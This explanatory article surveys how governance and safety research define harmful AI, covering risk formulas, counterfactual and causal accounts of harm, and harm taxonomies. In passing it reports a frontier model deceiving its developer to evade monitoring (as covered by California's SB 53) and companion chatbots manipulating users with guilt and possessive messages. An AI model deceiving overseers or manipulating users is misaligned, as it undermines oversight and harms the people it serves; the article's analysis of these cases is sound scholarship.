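# Defining harmful AI systems in governance and safety research

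## What does a definition of harmful AI have to settle?

Harmful AI is artificial intelligence that damages or could damage people, property, institutions or the environment. No single definition serves all the governments, researchers and AI companies that use the idea, because they need it for different decisions. Legislators use it to decide which products to ban and which accidents a company must report. The people who keep public registers of AI accidents use it to decide which news stories to enter, and the companies that build the most capable models use it to decide when to hold one back.

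Almost everyone agrees that a death or a fraud is bad, but people disagree about whether a near miss counts, whether a newspaper's lost income belongs on the same list of harms as a broken leg, and whether the fault lies with a program or with the person who used it. The definition of an AI incident affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

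### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained program itself. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers (the parameters), fixed by training, and an architecture that determines how the computer combines them. Before people can chat with a model, someone has to add an interface, and usually also adds filters, standing instructions, stored data and access to other software. The model and these additions together are an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for today's neural networks in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing more than 80 official documents and 896 academic papers.

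Most official definitions of an AI system derive from the wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a machine-based system with explicit or implicit objectives that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can affect physical or virtual environments. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has nearly the same text (European Commission, *Article 3*) but adds that systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". EU legislators amended much of the Act in July 2026 but left this definition alone, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

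Official texts define models in less detail. The OECD calls a model "a core component of an AI system". The AI Act doesn't define models in general, only "general-purpose" models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, adds that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems.

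The boundary between a model and the service built on it matters when something goes wrong. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model. The service returned after OpenAI added some disclosures. But Sun and colleagues observe that the data may already have been embedded in the model, in which case changing the service would not remove it.

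This wording does not separate harmful systems from harmless ones. The OECD left liability and harmful effects out of its definition so that each government could make its own rules about them.

### Hazard, incident and risk

A harm is a change for the worse for someone or something whose interests count, though philosophers disagree about what it has to be worse than. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* classes an event as an AI hazard if the system could plausibly have led to harm but did not. Safety engineers use "hazard" more broadly, for any potential source of harm, including a standing condition such as a corroded valve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, uses the word this way. In both senses, a hazard can exist before anyone is harmed.

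Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to explain how risk differs from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. Formally, they treat risk as a list of triplets: what can happen, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. Without the probabilities, the list describes the hazard.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" with the severity of that harm. The formula comes from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) traces many product-safety standards to an international guide with almost identical wording. "Combination" is vague, but the usual reading is multiplication, which *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI harms, adopts explicitly.

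Multiplication has an awkward consequence. Suppose that one accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10 people. Another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and would kill 10,000. The expected number of deaths is the same:

- 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01
- 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01

Multiplying probability by consequence can rate a rare, severe harm the same as a frequent, minor one. Kaplan and Garrick thought these were "clearly not the same thing at all", and preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence rather than probability *times* consequence. The Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) reports that many people consider the simple product unsuitable for very large accidents, and that this view is common in the nuclear sector.

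Some regulators build the distinction into a limit line on a chart that plots the frequency of accidents against the number of people they kill. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the two accidents above sit on the same line. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a steeper line reflects an aversion to accidents with many deaths. For example, the permitted frequency might fall a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. There are three tenfold rises between 10 deaths and 10,000, so if the ten-death accident is exactly at the limit, the larger one may happen at most once in a billion years, and its actual frequency of once in a million years is a thousand times too high.

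Not every regulator gives large accidents extra weight. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) told its inspectors of chemical sites to be guided by unweighted expected deaths, because research had cast doubt on the extra weighting. HSE has since withdrawn the document, but the position is reasonable. A thousand accidents that kill ten people each cause as many deaths as one accident that kills ten thousand. Whether the single catastrophe is worse depends on what else it destroys, which a death count doesn't measure.

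A rule can also depend only on the severity of harm, not its probability. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable models, tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage. The accident with 10,000 deaths meets that threshold, but the one with 10 deaths does not, however often it happens. A practical argument for such rules in AI is that legislators can set a number of deaths without knowing the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues stress how little historical data exists for estimating those probabilities.

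### One model in three settings

"Harmful" can describe an event, a use, a system or a model. These are easy to confuse, so it helps to consider one language model in three places where it might run.

Most of the answers a chatbot gives the public hurt nobody, but one of them may. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes this incident among 9,001 collected from public databases. The harmful thing there was an event, one answer to one person. If a customer has the chatbot write letters for a fraud, the harmful thing is the use, and the software may be working exactly as its makers built it. Neither case shows that the chatbot as a whole is harmful. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *Risk levels*, puts customer service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risk and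 carry few duties or none.

The same model could be used in a recruitment department to read applications and draw up a shortlist. If the tool relied on applicants' names and produced discriminatory results, an example from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the harm would lie in a pattern across many decisions, and no single rejection would look like an accident. The harm would come from the system, which includes the model, its instructions, its data and the authority the employer has given it. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use regardless of which model the system contains.

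Finally, if the model remains unreleased in a laboratory, it has no customers or applicants, so there is no harmful event or use to point to. People may still call it dangerous because of what it could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers can make this kind of judgement about a model and its capabilities before releasing it.

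Laws differ in how far they cover AI systems before release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. But "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that uses an unreleased system in its own business may already fall outside the exemption. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on "frontier" models (the most capable ones), covers more of what happens before release. One of the events it covers is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The wording that Sidhu and colleagues reproduce does not require the model to be on sale.

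### Six choices

The parameters were identical in all three settings, but everything around them changed, and a definition of harmful AI has to specify how much of that counts. Every such definition involves six choices, which are sometimes left unstated.

1. Which systems does it cover? The OECD's wording runs from simple programs to complex ones, while SB 53 concerns frontier models alone. The AI Act leaves out systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a weapon that kills as intended falls outside it.

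2. Which harms count? Safety engineers have mainly dealt with physical and environmental damage and, increasingly, with some psychological harm, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The OECD's list for incidents is longer, and puts breaches of intellectual property law alongside injury.

3. Harm to whom? The affected party may be a person, a group, an organisation, a whole society or the natural environment. In the same month as the Gemini incident, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google altered its search algorithms. Allmendinger and colleagues count that as an AI incident too. A definition restricted to bodily injury would miss it.

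4. Through what cause? "Directly or indirectly" is the usual phrase, and it is a generous one. CSET asks for a clear link to the AI system's behaviour. If a child dials a random number on a phone that happens to contain an AI assistant, the bill is not an AI harm. The cause may also be misuse, a malfunction or the wide adoption of AI across a society, and a definition can include some of these and leave out others.

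5. How severe must it be? Under the AI Act, damage to health or property has to be "serious" before it makes a serious incident, and a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be irreversible as well. The OECD lists further dimensions, among them how many people the harm affects and whether it could recur.

6. Does the judgement come before or after the event? CSET distinguishes four degrees. Some harms have occurred, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018. Others are probable, because a deployed system has a known weakness. Implied harms rest on indirect evidence: a 2020 study found that an X-ray model trained on common datasets under-diagnosed some groups of patients, which makes it likely that deployed models with similar training do the same. Speculative harms, such as an accidental nuclear launch by an AI system that does not exist, expose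 nobody at present.

Calling AI a "dangerous technology" settles none of the six points. The phrase applies equally to the chatbot, the recruitment tool and the model in the laboratory, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do differently about each. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it depends on the boat. Calling AI dangerous identifies only the hazard. Touzet and colleagues make a similar complaint about much current testing, because a model's capabilities are sources of risk and a capability score doesn't measure the likelihood or amount of harm. Chlorine is dangerous too, but HSE's inspectors of chemical sites still had to consider the scale of the hazard and the people living nearby.

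### What hangs on the choice

The effect of a definition is clearest in reporting duties. The EU's AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report any other serious incident. California's SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU definition mainly covers realised harm and excludes near misses, whereas California's includes some events that only raise the risk of harm. So if a frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's monitoring in the way SB 53 describes, and nobody is harmed, the developer must report it in California but not under the EU's definition of a serious incident.

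Bans on AI systems have to work before anyone is harmed. EU legislators added two prohibitions to the AI Act that apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as covering the placing of systems on the market. A company therefore has to be able to tell from the definition alone whether its product is lawful before releasing it.

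Who is liable for a harm depends on what is identified as its cause. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that the components added around the model had brought out the behaviour. If the court had not distinguished the model from the system built on it, it would not have had this reason to choose between the two companies.

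A licensing scheme would need a severity threshold or a tolerable level of risk, and probably both. Touzet and colleagues sketch a scheme in which developers model the paths from hazard to harm, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with preset limits when they certify a system for deployment. For the two accidents with 0.01 expected deaths, the regulator would have to decide whether to accept the risk of both.

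The choice of affected party determines what companies tell the public. Firms listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important, which makes the investor the party that counts. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made before and after them. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not include the Turkish outlets' loss in either of the filings it made around that incident.

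Definitions also affect what researchers study. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts help to produce for governments, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in its 2025 edition. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed its focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped those four subjects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. Their removal is not evidence that the harms have become rarer.

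## When has an AI system harmed someone, and compared with what?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an invented dispute to show how hard it is to say when an automated system has harmed someone. A hospital uses an AI system to check brain scans for tumours. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies because it was not removed. The family says that a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy, so the death can fairly be compared only with other outcomes that the same policy could have produced. Both sides accept the same facts but disagree about the baseline, the situation with which to compare the death.

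### Worse off than without it

The most widely held view of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if she is worse off overall than she would have been without it. On this view, an AI system that misses a tumour on a scan harms the patient if a doctor reading the scan instead would have found it, but not if the doctor would have missed it too.

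*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) applies this test to diagnoses a clinician makes with an AI tool. The tool causes a missed cancer only if she would have caught the cancer without it, and causes a correct diagnosis only if she would otherwise have got the diagnosis wrong.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. Suppose that an agent, which may be a person or an AI system, takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. For outcomes that one can list, the harm is:

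h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

- ā is the default action, which sets the baseline. For a drug, it might be giving no treatment.
- y′ is an outcome that might have followed from the default action, and Σ means adding up over all such outcomes.
- P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y′, given everything that actually happened.
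- U is utility, a number for how good the result is for the affected person.
- max{0, …} turns negative differences into zero, so that only the possibilities in which the person would have been better off add to the harm.

Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit. Averaging h over an action's possible outcomes estimates its harm in advance.

The difficult term is P(y′ | a, x, y), because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Richens and colleagues calculate it from a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, with random terms for whatever the equations leave out. They keep the values of the random terms that fit what happened, change the action to the default, and work out the new outcome.

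### Two drugs with the same recovery rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients and has two treatments, each with an 80% survival rate. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. The harsh drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

To find the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover without treatment. Half of the people whom the harsh drug kills would therefore have lived without it. With "no treatment" as the default action, the figures for 1,000 patients are:

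| | No treatment | Mild drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Patients who die | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0 | 300 | 400 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected harm is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the harsh one. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the mild drug. Its lower expected harm is a reason for this preference that survival rates do not provide.

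But a clinical trial could not have produced the last two rows of the table. It would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug. These figures fit any harm between 0 and 0.2, because the 200 patients who die on a drug might all have died without it, or might all have lived. The difference between the drugs comes entirely from assumptions about why patients die, which the example simply states but someone in a real hospital would have to defend.

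The problem also affects attempts to find out whether an AI system's own model of the world predicts harm from its decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer cannot infer this from the system's behaviour alone, and can at best put bounds on the predicted harm.

### What maximising expected utility leaves out

Designers often build AI systems to maximise expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Richens and colleagues show that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default action by exactly its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for the mild drug and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the harsh drug, so a system that maximises expected utility ranks them equally. For such a system, an equal increase in expected benefit offsets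 any increase in expected harm.

Their remedy is to maximise U − λh, where λh is a penalty for harm and the designer chooses λ. The mild drug then scores 0.8 and the harsh drug 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours the mild one.

For this disease, a designer could get the same effect more simply, for instance by scoring a death from the harsh drug as worse than a death from the mild drug. But the same scoring would favour the more harmful drug in a group of patients where the harsh drug kills only people who would have died anyway and the mild drug kills some who would have lived. Richens and colleagues prove that every objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome has this kind of problem. There is always some change in the environment after which a policy that is best by that objective does needless harm, even if the system is retrained in the new environment.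 Harm is "needless" if another action would do less expected harm without lowering the person's expected utility.

The theorem assumes a default action and at least two others, though one other is enough when the objective is the person's own utility. Outcomes must matter enough that, for any two actions, the best result of each is better than the worst result of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated breaks this condition. The change must affect only how outcomes depend on actions, and no hidden factor can influence both the choice of action and the outcome.

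The paper's abstract describes standard algorithms as "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. This overstates the theorem, which shows that a bad environment exists, not that a system is likely to encounter it. When the objective is the person's own expected utility, the needlessly harmful action can only be tied for best, since a maximiser never picks anything worse. In that case, the theorem shows that nothing in the objective breaks the tie in favour of the less harmful action.

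Penalising risk instead of harm leads to odd results. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, and Alice loses $2,000 if she would otherwise have lost $100. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because the trade does not change the variance. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough does make the trade, if harm is measured against a default of leaving the investment alone.

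The penalty can also matter in practice. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and estimated that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Some researchers count how many people an action harms. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's harm rate as the share of people who would have done better under an alternative that is worse on average. An action can be better on average and still have a high harm rate.

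Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments by how many patients do better on each can produce a circular ranking. In their invented tuberculosis example, one-sixth of untreated patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing.

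The circle depends on ignoring how much better or worse each patient does and on changing the baseline from no treatment to strong antibiotics halfway through. The formula of Richens and colleagues, used with a single default action, gives each treatment one harm score, so no circle can arise. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, without comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened otherwise. This avoids the circle and the unobservable probabilities, but it makes the mild and harsh drugs equal again. The ranking also depends on how the outcomes are scored, and Sawant and Stensrud can put the three tuberculosis treatments in any order by changing the scores.

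### Backup causes and missing favours

Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous military drone that is choosing whether to bomb a camp. There are two camps close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If it had held back, the rebels would have killed them anyway, so the refugees are no worse off than they would have been, and under the simple counterfactual account the drone did not harm them. Beckers and colleagues take it as obvious that the drone did harm them. Philosophers call this problem preemption, where one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced.

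Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by separating direct harm from total harm. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. To calculate the direct harm, Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice does not steal the clubs but hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve did not steal anything, so Bob would still have his clubs, and Alice therefore harmed him. The same method works for the drone if one holds fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack.

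It is less clear when to use the method. If a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from taking $2, most people would say the thief harmed Bob. If Eve is about to torture Bob to death and a distant marksman, unable to stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain, many would say the marksman did not harm Bob. The two cases have identical causal equations. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the thief and total harm for the marksman, which gives the intuitive answer in both. But someone has to decide which kind of harm matters before doing the calculation, and Beckers and colleagues object that this lets people tailor the result.

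The other standard difficulty is that the account counts withholding a favour as harm. If Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, but hardly anyone would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action here is to keep the clubs. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

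This is sensible, but the answer now depends on a judgement about what Alice owed Bob. Similarly, whether the AI system that overlooked the tumour harmed the patient or merely failed to help depends on the standard of reading the patient could count on.

### A causal account with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues define harm through causation and a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harmful. An act harms a person if two conditions hold:

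1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility d.
2. There is some alternative act such that doing the actual act *rather than* the alternative caused this outcome *rather than* a better one.

They use a definition of "caused" by Halpern. Roughly, an act caused an outcome if the alternative would have changed that outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were. In the drone case, the definition allows holding fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack. Without the bombing, the refugees would then have lived, so the bombing caused their deaths. If the default is that people stay alive, the drone harmed them.

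If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, he causes Robin to go without them. But if the default is that Robin has no clubs, Robin is no worse off than the default, so Batman hasn't harmed him. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, the default is plausibly that Robin gets them, and keeping them would then harm him. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

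Beckers and colleagues also consider a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. A collision is eight seconds away, and the car's design allows its driver, Bob, ten seconds to react to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing, then on the simple counterfactual account it did not harm Bob, because his utility would have been 0 if it had done nothing.

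The causal account finds harm. Hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary car, and without the turn into the fence Bob would have been unhurt. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add a measure of the amount:

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

Here u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, and u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome it is compared with. If several comparisons are possible, the harm is the largest result. With a default of 1, the harm to Bob is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

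The manufacturer can reply that the alternative was worse. Beckers and colleagues address this with a stricter notion, "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative act would not in fact have turned out worse for the person. By that standard the car did not strictly harm Bob. But Bob says that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the list of options includes alerting the driver, and Bob is right about his driving, then the car did strictly harm him. The answer therefore depends on which options belong on the list, and a court could take evidence on that.

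The causal account gives different figures from those of Richens and colleagues, who found that the harsh drug harms 10% of patients and the mild drug 0%. *Quantifying Harm* takes the patient's recovery as the default and compares every available treatment. On this account, the harsh drug harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, because it killed them regardless of what the disease would have done later. The mild drug harms 16%, because four-fifths of the 20% who die after taking it would have survived on the harsh drug. Both methods rate the harsh drug as more harmful, but only the causal account counts the mild drug as harming anyone.

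Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so looks better than one that uses the harsh drug. This is true if the only aim is to minimise harm. Under the penalised objective, no treatment scores 0.5 and the harsh drug 0.8 − 0.1λ, so withholding treatment scores higher, and the objection applies, only if the designer sets the penalty λ above 3.

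Richens and colleagues object in turn that the causal account counts too many cases as harm. A soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the causal account the officer harmed the soldier. This seems wrong, and it results from holding a fact fixed, the same method that gave the right answer about the drone.

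To apply either account, someone has to choose the variables, the available actions, the utilities and either a default action or a default utility. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility a strength because it lets people who disagree about harm see where they disagree. That helps in a negotiation or a trial, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to give a system a number in advance.

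### Harming and wronging

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used a narrower notion of harm to ask what conduct the criminal law may prohibit. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he distinguished harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong, meaning conduct that violates a person's rights without justification or excuse. Harm in the sense relevant to law must be both. Richens and colleagues and the AI companions researchers discussed below cite Feinberg as a source for the counterfactual account. He did use a counterfactual comparison, but his test also required that the setback be wrongful.

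The two parts, a setback and a wrong, can occur separately, as in the recruitment department from the previous section. An applicant who loses a job to a stronger candidate after a fair assessment suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged her. If the software marks down another applicant because of his name, and he would have been rejected on his qualifications anyway, the employer has wronged him even though his chances of getting the job were no worse. A law that prohibited only AI systems that leave people worse off would not cover his case, which is one reason to protect rights separately.

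The self-driving car example shows the opposite problem. Beckers and colleagues accept that the manufacturer might admit to harming Bob but argue that the harm was justified. If the justification holds, the injury is a harm under their definition but not in Feinberg's legal sense.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that harm, unlike blame, need not have a moral component, since natural events such as earthquakes can harm people. Yet their default utility often depends on what a person is entitled to expect, as with the caddy's golf clubs, so their definition still relies on moral judgements. Feinberg's version has the advantage of putting these judgements in a separate condition, where people can argue about them openly. But it would be too narrow for a register of AI incidents, which typically needs to record that a system led "directly or indirectly" to an injury before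 anyone has established fault.

### A companion, no companion or a better companion

AI companions are systems that people bond with as they do with friends, family or romantic partners. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) say that a companion does harm if its user or other people are worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one.

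These baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose a lonely man's well-being would be 4 out of 10 without an AI companion. It is 6 with the one he has, which sends reproachful messages whenever he sees his friends, and it would be 8 with one that encouraged him to go out. He is 2 points better off than he would be with no companion, but 2 points worse off than he would be with the encouraging one.

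Chatbots have shown this kind of possessive behaviour. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was in love with the chatbot. Knox and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that popular companions often respond to a goodbye with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. For comparison, Knox and colleagues imagine a companion that tells the user to enjoy the time with friends.

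Some traits are clearly harmful only when compared with a better design. An AI companion need never die or move away, and some users feel guilty about leaving one. Knox and colleagues concede that human relationships may be no better in this respect, since bereavement and separation cause great suffering. They still classify the lack of a natural ending as harmful because a designer could make the companion's role end, and in their view "establishing harm requires only one viable counterfactual".

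The paper treats the withdrawal of a product similarly. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from its main interface, some users mourned the loss. The paper compares this case with a companion whose makers had planned for its discontinuation and prepared users for it.

Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as hypotheses and suggest randomised trials to test them. A trial could assign people to AI companions that differ only in whether they send the reproachful messages. This would measure the harm compared with the version that doesn't send them, but the researchers would need a third group with no companion to learn whether the product did any good.

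A weakness of the "better design" baseline is that almost any product could be better. Knox and colleagues say they do not count a failure to benefit as harm, but the lonely man's missing 2 points could be either an injury or a benefit that the designer failed to provide. The definition relies on the word "responsibly" to distinguish the two, so it needs a standard of responsible design, much as the causal account needs a default utility.

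Using only the "no companion" baseline would be worse, because a company could then excuse any avoidable injury as long as its product did more good than harm overall. By the same reasoning, a carmaker could excuse faulty brakes because the owner is better off with the car than without one. The right comparison depends on the decision. A regulator considering whether to ban companions for children needs to know how the children would fare without them. Deciding whether a company should have removed the reproachful messages requires a comparison with the same companion without those messages.

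## Which harms have been listed, and harms to whom?

A baseline can show whether somebody is worse off, but it leaves open which losses a definition of harmful AI should cover and who can suffer them. Researchers have mostly answered both questions with lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 of these lists, with 1,725 entries in total. The lists differ in vocabulary and, more seriously, in whether an entry has to be a harm at all.

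### Being denied something and being demeaned

Research on fairness in machine learning began with decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach called the harm in such cases allocative harm and distinguished it from representational harm. According to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a system does allocative harm when it unfairly deprives members of a social group of important opportunities or resources. It does representational harm when its outputs affect what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society.

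A recruitment tool that marks applicants down for their names does allocative harm. Many textbook cases of representational harm come from search engines. Researchers found that searches for "doctor" returned more pictures of men than of women, and that searches for "Black girls" returned pornographic websites while searches for "white girls" did not. These results did not directly deprive anyone of a job or a loan.

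The two kinds of harm are often connected. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney showed that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people. Such an advertisement is demeaning in itself, and an employer who sees it when looking up an applicant may decide not to interview her. The data used to represent people can be skewed before anyone trains a model. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) mathematically defines two forms of stereotyping in such data and shows how each leads to allocative harm.

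*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) maintains that representational harm can be damaging in its own right, even if nothing further follows from it. But its example is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's argument that stereotypes serve to justify oppression, and oppression is a further effect. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) has a better example, in which the harm is small but doesn't depend on any later consequence. Someone in a lesbian partnership who was thinking about a wedding searched for pictures of lesbian weddings and was "so sick of" seeing straight ones.

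The size of this loss is hard to establish. The formula of Richens and colleagues would give a figure close to zero for any single search. The loss becomes large only when added up across everyone who sees such results over many years, and it is not clear how to calculate that total.

Allocative harm is easier to count in principle, since an employer's rejections leave records. But *Characteristics of Harmful Text* notes that researchers rarely measure the real-world disparities that result from text written by language models. The paper therefore adds a third notion, capability fairness, which means that a model performs equally well for different groups unless there is a good reason for the difference. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, but a gap in test scores doesn't make anyone worse off until somebody uses the model for something.

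### From two kinds of harm to dozens

A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine neither deprives a social group of anything nor demeans one, so language models called for longer lists. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
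- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with computers
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

They kept the risks that people had already observed in language models apart from those they merely expected.

Shelby and colleagues reviewed what computing researchers already call a harm. They searched a large database of computing literature, followed up citations and added reports from outside academia, which gave them 172 papers and frameworks. Two researchers recorded every kind of harm they found, and the team then grouped the results into five types, merging similar labels such as "physical injury" and "physical harm". Two of the types are allocative and representational harm. A third, quality-of-service harm, happens when a system works worse for some people than for others, as speech recognition often does. Interpersonal harm is damage to relations between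 people, such as online stalking. Social system harm is damage to society at large, such as growing inequality.

A survey of this kind can find only harms that somebody has already written down. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are academic and mostly reflect a European worldview, and that people who suffer a harm may describe it differently from the scholars who study it. They also worry that a checklist can keep its users from imagining harms that aren't on it.

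*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists nine types of harm with 69 subdivisions. A group of more than 25 volunteers developed the taxonomy from incidents, using the AIAAIC Repository, an independent public register of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation that then held more than 1,500 entries. The nine types are harms to autonomy, physical harms, psychological harms, reputational harms, financial and business harms, harms to human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural harms, political and economic harms, and environmental harms.

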